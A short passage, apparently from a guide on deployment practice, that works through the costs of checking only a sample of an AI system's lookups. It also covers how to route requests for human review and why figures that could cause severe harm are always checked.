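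The main objection to selective checking is that its estimates may be wrong. If 5% of lookups were wrong instead of 1%, a check would prevent $22.50 of loss on average, and the deployer should check all 900. The monthly sample of 50 lookups protects against this. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would have a 90% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. One error wouldn't prove the rate had risen, but it would be a good reason to check more lookups. The sample reduces the net gain by $275 a month, which seems a reasonable price for the warning.

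A deployer that checks only some outputs also needs a reliable way to choose them. Software can sort requests by operation and number of records, and send any it can't classify to a person. It shouldn't rely on how confident a reply sounds.

In most cases, the deployer should check every output until it has enough results to estimate p, and then check selectively. It should keep checking every figure that could cause severe or permanent harm if wrong, however few errors the samples contain.
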